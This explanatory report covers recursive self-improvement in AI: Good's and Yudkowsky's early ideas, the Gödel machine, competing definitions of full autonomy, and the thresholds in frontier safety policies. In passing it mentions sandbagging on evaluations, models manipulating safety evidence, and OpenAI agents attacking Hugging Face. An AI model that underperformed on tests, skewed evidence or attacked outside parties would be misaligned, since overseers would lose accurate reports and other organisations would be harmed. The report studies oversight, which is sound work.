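# Fully autonomous recursive self-improvement in AI: what would count as it, and whether it should wait for human control

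## What is recursive self-improvement, and where does the idea come from?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. Programmers call a procedure "recursive" when it takes its own output as its next input. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, explains the idea with a family tree. To list someone's ancestors, you ask who their parents are, then ask the same about each parent, and so on. RSI goes down the tree instead of up, because people ask an AI to build a better AI, its child, and then ask the child to build a child of its own.

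Recursive self-improvement (RSI) already happens in a loose sense, since AI companies use their current models to write code and run experiments for the next ones, while people direct the work. Fully autonomous RSI is the extreme case, in which AI designs, builds and judges the next model, its successor, and no step needs a human. Definitions of this extreme case differ, and some writers reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for it. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term only for an AI that can design and develop its own successor entirely alone, and adds that no such system exists yet.

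### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its weights, a very large set of numbers, determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A company produces the weights by training the model, not by writing them by hand. People work on what to train, on which material and by what method. Anthropic divides this work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting results, choosing what to try next).

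The work starts when a researcher suspects that some change to the model's internal layout or training recipe will help. The researcher tries it on small models first, because a full-sized run costs too much to spend on a guess. An AI system can run such an experiment once somebody has specified it. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at this, but does much worse at choosing which goals to pursue.

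Next, engineers write the programs that spread training over many chips, and they gather and filter the text and other material the model will learn from. AI already does much of this work. Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs. Language models can also generate and grade their own training data, according to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), a review of self-improving systems.

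Then the company trains the model, usually in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right continuation slightly more likely. Repeated over an enormous body of text, these adjustments give the model a working knowledge of language, facts and code. The staff mostly have to keep the run going, which can be difficult. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude the problem, and Claude traced it to one obscure debugging flag in about two hours.

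In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug, a scoring method rates each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI can write the tasks and do the scoring. Letting AI do the scoring needs more care than letting it write the code, because the scores shape how the finished model behaves.

The last steps are evaluating the model and deciding whether to release it. Testers measure what the model can do and look for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, and AI can run many of these tests and summarise the results. The company's leaders still decide whether to sell access to the model, hold it back, or use it inside the company, where it may start work on its own successor.

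Automation of AI research means AI doing these research and engineering tasks, whether or not people still direct the work. It can go very far without becoming fully autonomous RSI. If an AI did everything except choose the goals and approve the release, each round of improvement would be much faster, but people could still stop the process.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine and Yudkowsky's seed AI

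The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea of recursive self-improvement (RSI) its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind (quoted in History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). The phrase now means a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability, of the kind that RSI might cause.

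Good called this machine the last invention that people will ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The technology site Gizmodo includes that condition, but many quotations leave it out. Despite this caveat, Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

The first two steps of Good's argument are hard to fault. The last step, the intelligence explosion, is a prediction, though Good sounded certain of it. Each improvement may be harder to make than the one before, or may have to wait for chips and experiments, in which case machines would still design better machines but without an explosion. Good also starts with a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything. The systems that now help with AI research outperform people at some tasks and depend on them for others, and his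 argument doesn't address how a self-improvement loop behaves while that is the case.

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, proposed what he called a seed AI, designed from the outset to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. At first it could only work on small parts of itself, judged by clear measures of performance that the programmers supplied, and the programmers would do nearly all the real improving.

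His most useful distinction is between weakly and strongly self-improving processes. He splits any such process into an improver and what it works on. Human culture is his example of the weak kind, because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, but the brains that do the work stay roughly the same. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains also improve the improver, which is what writers on RSI mean when they stress improving the capacity to improve. Learning to translate better makes a model better at a task, but learning to spot flaws in training methods makes it better at the work that produces its successor, which may then spot flaws that its predecessor missed.

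By that test, AI research was only weakly self-improving for most of its history, because the methods and computers got better but the people doing the research improved little, if at all. Automating AI research changes who or what does the improving, which is the reason to treat it differently from other labour-saving software.

Yudkowsky was more careful about the consequences than his later reputation for alarm might suggest. He warned that nobody could count on a feeble AI to bootstrap itself to intelligence, and that exponential growth in human culture was no guide to how a strongly self-improving process would grow, early or late. He also described stages in the balance between programmers and AI. In the third, the AI has taken over a significant share of the work, but progress still comes almost entirely from the programmers' creativity. This is fairly close to what Anthropic described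 in 2026. In the fourth, both make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it. His list stopped there, though the obvious next stages were parity and then an AI that outdoes its programmers. He remarked that the field treated such talk as taboo.

### The Gödel machine

Neither Good nor Yudkowsky specified how a self-improving system would determine whether a change to itself was an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) proposed that the system should change itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. The name honours the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

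A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its complete initial code, whatever its makers know about the environment, and a utility function, meaning a formula for what counts as success. In the typical version, utility at time t is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

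u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

Here r is the reward at each time step, T is the machine's last step, and E is the expected value given the current state of the machine and its surroundings. The searcher generates candidate rewrites of the code and tries to prove, for each one, that making it now gives a higher u than leaving the code as it is. When it finds a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

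In that theorem, "leaving the code as it is" includes continuing the search and perhaps finding something better later. If a rewrite would give a small gain now but rule out a much larger one later, the theorem is false, so no sound proof of it exists and the machine keeps searching. Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine does make is globally optimal, relative to the axioms, the utility function and the resources available. If the axioms misdescribe the world, a rewrite can be harmful even when the proof is valid.

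Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine, mainly because of the proof requirement. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so even a machine with unlimited computing power must skip some rewrites that would help. As Schmidhuber acknowledges, a real machine must also skip every rewrite whose benefit it cannot prove within its limits of time and memory.

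The larger obstacle for today's AI is that nobody knows how to write the axioms. To prove that a change would make a language model more useful, the searcher would need a formal description of how billions of weights will behave after training and how the model's users will respond. Researchers have no such description. They change the mix of training data, train a model and test it. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, a report for the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, Schlak (2026) attributes the practical problem to the difficulty of constructing such proofs. Schmidhuber's reply to the logical limit was that humans cannot do much either where no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. That seems wrong about engineering, where people regularly improve things without a proof that the change will work.

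Later systems still rewrite themselves but no longer require the proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, one of several that Zhang and colleagues review, lets an AI agent rewrite the code that organises its work and uses test results to judge which versions are better. This makes the idea practical, but a good score is evidence only that a change helped on the test, and the new version may be worse at something the test leaves out. Zhang and colleagues also find that even the most sophisticated of these systems still depend on outside benchmarks and on criteria designed by people.

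### What the "self" is now

Yudkowsky and Schmidhuber both pictured a program with access to its own code, editing itself. Current work rarely looks like that. A model that helps with AI research usually works on the code, data and training methods for a new model, rather than changing its own weights. Each round improves a whole research process, made up of many running copies of a model, a company's software and chips, and for now its staff. Schlak reports that no AI can yet produce a complete, improved copy of itself, though AI can already optimise small parts of its own software, such as the code that governs how fast a model trains.

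The early literature did not quite prepare people for today's frontier models, which are neural networks. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, lists neural networks among the designs for which self-improvement would be harder, because they weren't built for it. I. J. Good came closer in 1965, when he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

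Each successor is a new model, so its developers cannot take its behaviour for granted. A Gödel machine accepts a rewrite only if it can prove the rewrite better by its existing utility function, so its standard of success carries over from one version to the next. A newly trained model comes with no such proof. It may be more capable than its predecessor but less aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers and users intend less closely, and people find out by testing it. Zittrain adds that people might also ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better", and after a few generations the models could differ greatly from the first ones.

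People disagree about how soon this process could run without humans, and about what to do about it. Anthropic expects that AI able to build its successor could arrive before most institutions are ready, and in June 2026 it said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, Scientific American reported. In December 2025, OpenAI described RSI as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). By contrast, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that systems built on large language models will never rival human intelligence, as the Greek newspaper To Vima reports. Zittrain thinks that anyone with a firm timetable is either deluded or selling something. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace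 the Frontier* for slower progress in capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. By 30 November he was proposing a waiting period before a new frontier model may help to improve later ones, while conceding that no model can yet build its successor without human intervention, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day waiting period Anthropic has adopted is hopelessly inadequate.

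## What would make recursive self-improvement fully autonomous?

People who argue about how close fully autonomous RSI is often mean different things by it. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected definitions from 28 publications, starting with I. J. Good's, and found that most of the terms in them caught on only with the writers who coined them. "Recursive self-improvement" spread more widely, but without a single agreed meaning. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI is smart enough to design its own successor, from a "prosaic" version, in which AI companies become more productive at a compounding rate. One can reasonably say that RSI has begun in the prosaic sense but not in the maximalist sense.

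### The main definitions

Anthropic's definition is the maximalist one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* comes close, reserving the term for the full automation of AI research, with no human intervention needed. But the primer defines how a process runs, whereas Anthropic defines what an AI system can do. This difference matters for whether anyone should withhold full autonomy, because a company might own a model that could build its successor alone and never allow it to.

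*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines RSI much more broadly, as any process in which AI helps with AI research, the research produces better AI, and the better AI helps more. Full autonomy is a special case, which the team thinks could bring the most dramatic gains. The paper also counts improvements that don't involve code. AI might improve the design of later models, or leave behind useful data for them to learn from, such as proofs, software tools and worked solutions. Many AI systems might also divide up the work and specialise. Even a company that forbade its models to touch any training code could still have a feedback loop if it trained each model on what the last one wrote.

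*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, proposes a taxonomy of activity relevant to RSI. It finds that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that companies have disclosed no system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. A system might have one of these abilities without the other. It might design an excellent successor to a specification that people wrote, or pick good research questions but still depend on people to build anything.

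*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 research papers by what the system improves and how far people are removed from the process. The system may improve its behaviour while in use, its weights during training, the evaluator that scores its work, or the research process itself. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews each change. With a "human on the loop", an automatic signal such as a test suite or a proof checker scores the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a "closed loop", the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review.

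Nearly all the papers describe work with a human on the loop, but this is weak evidence about the most advanced systems because outsiders see only what the companies that own them choose to publish.

A closed loop can still be what Chen and colleagues call "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves itself against a fixed outside test that limits where the process can go. In open-ended RSI, the system also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement, so nothing outside it fixes what "better" means. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that neither axis covers who chose the objective or whether it is still the right one. That is a big gap here, because Anthropic says its models are bad at choosing goals.

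Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set a lower bar for autonomy. Their definition requires only that AI systems do "much of the work" of generating, evaluating and implementing successive improvements, with limited human direction. They also want anyone who uses the term to state how much people are still involved, and where. That request may be more useful than the definition, because "limited" could mean almost anything until someone says which decisions people still make.

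### Weak and strong recursion

By the broadest definitions, RSI is decades old. Genewein and colleagues give examples of weak loops that are arguably already running: automated searches for better network designs, automated tuning of training settings, and AI-assisted chip design. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, gives older examples. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more and better iron, and railways carried the materials for laying more railways. The essay calls this "weak recursion", in which a technology is a key input to better versions of itself. In "strong recursion", a technology autonomously plans and carries out the development of its successor, which has never happened as far as the author knows. The author supports laws to prevent AI companies from handing control to AI, but worries that people see evidence of weak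 recursion and announce strong recursion.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes the same split. Some observers see researchers' use of AI tools as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as something more mundane.

They could both be right about the same laboratory. Sienicki and Sienicki separate three claims: that AI can assist AI research, that better AI makes the assistance more valuable, and that the process becomes autonomous enough to sustain itself. Evidence for the first doesn't establish the other two. An AI might halve the time it takes to write an experiment that still has to wait a month for chips, or it might produce twice as many ideas without any more of them surviving testing.

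A process counts as recursive only if the improved version goes on to make further improvements, a sensible minimum set by the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*. Weak recursion can meet that minimum with people directing every round. *Iron Makes Iron* concedes that weak recursion could also be very fast, so calling it weak shouldn't reassure anyone about its effects.

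A few writers are stricter and reserve the term for a system that rewrites itself. The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* calls this "hard RSI", where the new version keeps the old one's memories and goals but runs more efficiently. In "easy RSI", AIs replace human researchers and build other, better AIs, which is enough for full autonomy. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. Genewein and colleagues answer that the word means only that the process feeds back into itself.

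### Chips, power and money

An AI that does all the research still runs on chips that people make, in buildings that people pay for. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, thinks this dependence rules out recursive self-improvement (RSI). He told Live Science, in *Could AI ever build itself?*, that a system would also have to enhance its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. By that standard, fully autonomous RSI would have to wait for AI that can design and run chip factories, or come close to doing so.

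Most of the other definitions are less demanding. Sienicki and Sienicki say that autonomy need not mean independence from human infrastructure. Anthropic assumes "enough compute" in its definition but doesn't require the AI to provide it. The terms Cunningham collected include Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's ASARA, which refers to AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. A remote worker can design a chip but can't manufacture one, so this threshold excludes physical work.

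Bentley's standard seems better suited to judging how far self-improvement could go than whether it is autonomous. Human research teams can work unsupervised even though they don't generate their own electricity. People who own the power supply can stop the process, but that doesn't mean they are needed to run it.

Someone who decides each month which of two proposed models gets to use a data centre is part of the research, because they are choosing what to build next, whereas someone who only pays for the data centre is supplying a resource.

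### A standing veto

If an AI does every step of the work but a person can stop it at any moment, the process could still be RSI under the AI Security Institute's wording, because it doesn't need anyone to intervene. In Chen and colleagues' scheme, the loop isn't closed if that person audits results and decides what to deploy.

Whether recursive self-improvement is fully autonomous depends largely on what happens when nobody responds. If the process stops until a person approves the next step, it needs a human, even if the AI could have continued alone. If it continues unless somebody objects, a human can intervene but isn't needed for it to proceed. A company could switch between these arrangements by changing one setting, without changing the AI's capabilities.

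Whether a step needs a human can mean either whether the AI could do it alone or whether the rules let it. Any proposal to withhold full autonomy from a capable system relies on this distinction, since it would have people keep requiring a human for work the AI could do alone. Requiring approval doesn't guarantee real control, because a person who approves everything unread also satisfies the rule.

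### Autonomy, recursion and generality

A self-improvement process is autonomous to the extent that it can run without people, recursive if one round makes the AI better at carrying out the next, and general to the extent that it improves a wide range of abilities. People discussing "self-improving AI" tend to conflate these properties, but existing systems often have only one or two of them.

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, is a good example. During training, it searched ahead from each position and usually found a better move than its neural network would have picked without searching. It then trained the network on the search results, and the improved network guided a better search in the next games. The training run needed no human players and was strictly recursive, because each improvement made the next one easier to find.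 But it had hardly any generality. Genewein and colleagues point out that the program's basic design stayed fixed throughout, and years of extra training at Go would not have taught it to design a better AlphaZero.

When an AI company uses each model to help build the next, the process is recursive and much more general, since the models write, code and reason about almost anything, but it is not fully autonomous.

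Ranking self-improving systems on a single scale is therefore risky. Live Science reports on a September 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, in which researchers in China propose five levels. At the lowest, people lead most of the development. At higher levels, systems identify their own weaknesses and decide how to fix them, and eventually they improve the way they improve. The lower levels mostly concern autonomy, while that last step concerns recursion. A company could push recursion a long way while its staff still chose every research direction, but a single scale makes it look as if the two must rise together.

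A fully autonomous process need not be fast. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, suggests imagining that the people in a sector vanish and asking how far its output would fall. Until now the answer has always been 100 per cent, because machines such as tractors need people to operate them. She uses "adequacy" for the point where output would first fall by less than 100 per cent and the machines could "just barely" keep going alone. An AI research process at that point would already be fully autonomous, as this report uses the term, but it could be much slower than one in which people and AI work together.

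Cotra's own definition of full automation is stricter about pace. The leading AI company would have to be able to fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25 per cent of its rate of progress, a threshold she calls pretty arbitrary. Because the definition allows for some loss, the staff could still contribute something useful without being indispensable.

### A checklist of steps

The definitions are easier to compare if you break the work into steps. Eight are enough for most purposes: set the goal, propose ideas, write code, run experiments, judge results, allocate compute, start the main training run, and deploy the new model. You can apply Cotra's test to each step by imagining that people are removed from that step alone. A human is *needed* if the step would then stop, either because the AI can't do it or because the rules forbid it to continue. A human is *present* if people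 watch or take part but the step would go on without them, and *absent* if nobody is involved.

Goal-setting is the step that outsiders can most easily misread. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Iron Makes Iron* suggests that human researchers very often specified those tasks, following objectives that managers and executives had set. If so, the estimate supports claims about AI's ability to code and run experiments but is little evidence of whether it can choose the goals.

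People can also decide in advance how to judge results. A test suite that an engineer wrote last year can run with nobody watching, yet it still applies the engineer's standard. It therefore helps to record both whether a person takes part in each round and whether the AI can change the test.

Automatic judging works best when something outside the model can check the answer. Chen and colleagues rank the available signals from strongest to weakest, starting with formal proof checkers and ending with a model's evaluation of its own work. They find that self-improvement has been stronger where the signal was stronger. Without an outside check, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and may make it worse. Almost all the new systems in the survey that critique their own output rely on such a check, which Chen and colleagues call a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability.

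For deployment, the release that matters is the internal one, since that is enough to let a model start work on its successor.

### Three cases

The table applies the checklist to a small research script, a company where AI writes most of the code but people choose the research, and a hypothetical system that trains and approves its own successor. Each entry describes the human's role.

| Step | AutoResearch | Company with AI coders | Self-approving system |
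|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Needed | Needed | Absent after the first round |
| Propose ideas | Absent | Needed for most | Absent |
| Write code | Absent | Needed to review it | Absent |
| Run experiments | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Judge results | Absent, but a person wrote the test | Needed | Absent |
| Allocate compute | Needed once, at the start | Needed | Absent |
| Start training | Absent for each short run | Needed | Absent |
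| Deploy | Needed to put the results to use | Needed | Present, with a stop button |

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released AutoResearch in March 2026. In AutoResearch, a person writes instructions in a text file, and an AI agent then works unsupervised on the training code for a small language model. The agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes and checks how well it predicts text that it hasn't seen. It keeps the change if the score improves and discards it if not, then tries another. The agent can repeat this all night, but its instructions don't allow it to change the scoring code.

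The many "absent" entries in AutoResearch's column reflect real autonomy between the start and the end of a session, but the script isn't a small version of fully autonomous RSI. The agent is a large commercial model, and it trains a tiny model that could never take over its job. After a year of nightly sessions, the agent would be no better at research than on the first night, unless its developer had upgraded it in the meantime. Someone at an AI company might use a trick that the agent found to train a better agent, but that loop would depend on a person to complete it.

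The company in the middle column is the opposite case. Its models help build their successors, but people are needed almost everywhere. This is much like current practice as the AI Security Institute describes it, where AI comes up with ideas and tests them itself on some projects, but people decide what the research should focus on and which findings to follow up.

An Anthropic experiment suggests where the boundary of full autonomy lies. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and a good score on the small version could not have guaranteed that it would. People were absent from most of the steps, but they were still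 needed to choose the question and judge the result.

Counting the steps would be misleading for such a company. Anthropic estimates that setting direction is less than 10% of the work, so automating everything else would leave people with very few hours of work, but the process would still stop without them. The entries can also change without any progress in AI. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. If a company stopped requiring it, the entry would change from "needed" to "present" or "absent", even though the same model would be doing the same work, perhaps less safely.

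The last column uses a hypothetical case in which a company gives a model a large stock of chips and tells it to build a more capable successor. The model chooses research questions, writes the code, runs small experiments and decides which results to believe. It divides the chips between further experiments and the main training run, then trains the new model, tests it, approves it and hands the work over to it. The successor then does the same. Staff receive reports and can press a stop button.

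People set the system's first goal, but somebody has to start any such process, so no system could qualify if that ruled it out. It makes more sense to apply the checklist from the second round onwards. By then the process doesn't need anyone, and having a stop button doesn't change that, though the button may be important for other reasons. If the company began requiring a signature before each handover, the process would no longer be fully autonomous, although the AI would be the same and would still meet Anthropic's definition.

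Whether the system is recursive and general depends on what its successors get better at. If each model scores higher on coding tests but is no better than the last at choosing research questions, the process is autonomous but only weakly recursive, and it could run for a long time while achieving little.

The hardest thing to specify in this example is the test that the successor has to pass. A fixed test written by people would keep the process within what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement. It would also stop being useful once every new model got nearly full marks, because the scores would no longer show which one was better. Then either people would have to write harder tests, which would make the process depend on them again, or the AI would have to write its own. Genewein and colleagues suspect that this is one of the points where RSI is most likely to stall or degenerate,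 since nobody yet knows how to produce reliable evaluations as fast as the models would improve. Fully autonomous RSI that lasted more than a few rounds would probably have to include an AI that sets the standard for its own successors.

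## Which thresholds have AI companies and governments written down?

A frontier safety policy is a document in which an AI company lists the dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and says what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published one. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that triggers added safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) each set capability thresholds for AI that does AI research.

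All three companies use both ability tests, which check what a model could do if the company let it, and effect tests, which check whether AI has sped up progress.

| Company | Ability test | Effect test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" | A new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Twice the earlier rate of progress, plausibly because of AI |
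| Google DeepMind | A model could do all the work of "any team" at Google that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

A model that meets either test crosses the threshold at OpenAI and Anthropic, which OpenAI calls Critical. Google DeepMind treats the two tests as separate levels and recommends tighter security for the one based on ability. OpenAI also has a lower level, High, for a model that helps its researchers as much as if each had gained a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant since 2024. High is an early warning, so that work on safety and security is well advanced before any model reaches Critical.

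### Could the model do the research?

A model could meet one company's ability test but not another's. For example, one that could do the whole research staff's work at four times the cost would meet Anthropic's test but probably not Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's phrase "any team" is ambiguous. It could mean at least one team, in which case a model could qualify by replacing a small group with a narrow job, or every team, which would make the standard close to Anthropic's.

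OpenAI's threshold is the vaguest. It treats a superhuman research scientist as a sign of "fully automated AI R&D", but an agent might design better experiments than any person and still be unable to keep a large training run going. It is unclear whether such an agent would meet the threshold.

A system can also pass an ability test but change little. Suppose a company's researchers share a fixed stock of chips that is always fully booked, and the company replaces the researchers with AI systems that are just as good and cost the same. The AI systems may produce far more ideas, but if choosing between ideas is no easier than before, the extra ideas wait for chips and progress continues at roughly the old pace.

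Even then, the result would be a real warning, because people would no longer be needed to do the research and the company could let the process run without them whenever it chose. Whether that matters at an ordinary pace depends on what the threshold is for. OpenAI says it worries that new capabilities and risks might appear faster than its oversight could deal with them. Someone more worried about AI successors that no person understands would want the warning even at an ordinary pace.

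A model's ability to do the work is hard to establish without giving it the work. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached an earlier version of its threshold, and that doing so needed more subjective assessments than it would like. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", where a model performs worse in a test than in real use, as a risk that could invalidate its evaluations.

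### Has progress sped up?

OpenAI's effect test uses the step from its o1 model to its o3 model as an example of one generation. To meet the test, the company would have to make an equivalent improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made about fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace, or roughly three generations of model, before the test was met. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, which seems right, because the models the threshold was supposed to prepare for would already exist.

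Anthropic sets a lower multiple but attaches more conditions. Let g be the current rate of progress in AI capabilities overall, e the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and h the fastest rate that it has observed without such help, over at least three model generations. The first condition is:

g ≥ 2 × max(e, h)

The second is that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, has plausibly caused much of the doubling, so progress would probably speed up further if the trend continued.

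Doubling the rate of AI progress more than doubles a year's gain, because gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, so the gain is 9 × 9 = 81-fold rather than 18-fold. Making every researcher twice as productive wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

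Anthropic can count a doubling that it "observes or expects", so a forecast could meet its test before the acceleration happens. But the forecast would be easy to dispute, and a company that wants to release a model would have a reason to wait for more data.

Under the July 2026 version of the policy, AI can greatly speed up research without meeting the effect test if something else slows progress at the same time. Suppose that progress used to run at 1 unit a year, that a chip shortage would have cut it to 0.4, and that AI raises it to 1.2. AI has tripled the rate, but 1.2 is well short of twice the old rate, so the test isn't met. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to catch the onset of dramatic RSI, and that the trend may simply continue if other factors keep cancelling out the help from AI. This is reasonable as long as the shortage lasts. If it ended, progress could accelerate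 quite suddenly in a company that had already handed much of its research to AI.

Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially", but it explains why it looks at its own rate of progress as well as test scores. An outsider might put much more effort than the developer did into drawing most dangerous abilities out of a model. But Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own experience is a fair guide to what its models can achieve there.

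Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by frontier companies of how much research they have automated, how much compute they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in their models comes from AI-generated ideas. Without those figures, an outsider who saw the rate of progress double couldn't tell whether AI or a new data centre had caused it.

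Using both kinds of test makes sense, because each can be met when the other is not. If AI did 95 per cent of the work and people did the rest, progress might triple without the ability test being met. If AI could do all the work but no faster than people, only the ability test would be met. But neither test directly measures autonomy. OpenAI defines its Critical level as the ability to self-improve recursively, yet a laboratory with good enough AI tools could meet the effect half of the definition even if people approved every experiment.

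Anthropic's reporting rules contain the closest thing to a test of autonomy. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must cover any model it is using internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". This test depends on what Anthropic is doing with a model, so applying it doesn't require guessing what the model could do or what has caused a speed-up. But meeting the test only creates a duty to report.

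### Who decides, and what happens next

Each company judges its own models. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, calls the governance section thin and objects that the framework relies on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders.

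OpenAI has promised the most drastic response. It requires stronger security for a model that reaches the High level of self-improvement. At the Critical level, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI would write that standard itself, so the length of the halt depends partly on how soon it agrees on one.

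No developer has yet had to show what such a halt means for self-improvement, but OpenAI uses the same wording for cybersecurity, where there is a precedent. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The halt that followed was only partial, though apparently expensive. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security, while many other workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to safer systems. OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly because its agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and described stronger safeguards for release.

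The Hugging Face attack had already raised doubts about how OpenAI applies the Critical label. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold works. Self-improvement would probably be harder to judge, because there may be no single incident to assess.

Anthropic recommends that any developer whose models cross its threshold make a strong case that even the developer's chief executive couldn't misuse them to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. It adds that AI may by then be producing much of the evidence, so reviewers should consider whether a model has manipulated it. This is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if its rivals don't.

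Its plans for itself are more modest and include keeping central logs of all critical development work, using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and systematically testing its models' alignment. If it removes important information from the public version of a Risk Report on a model past the threshold, at least one outside reviewer must see a fuller version and publish comments.

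Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, before it releases a model at either level or puts it to high-risk use inside the company. It lists automating AI research as an example of high-risk use. This requirement targets the self-improvement loop more directly than OpenAI's halt does, even though it lets development continue without a safety case. The company could finish training a model but couldn't let it work on a successor until somebody had accepted the safety case for that use.

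### How the wording has changed

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, described an AI that improves itself, and so gets better at improving itself, until its abilities surge faster than people can react, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. The April 2025 version moved self-improvement out of a broader category called model autonomy and into its own category with its own thresholds. Two other parts of model autonomy, the ability to act alone for long periods and the ability to survive and copy itself, moved to a list of topics for further research.

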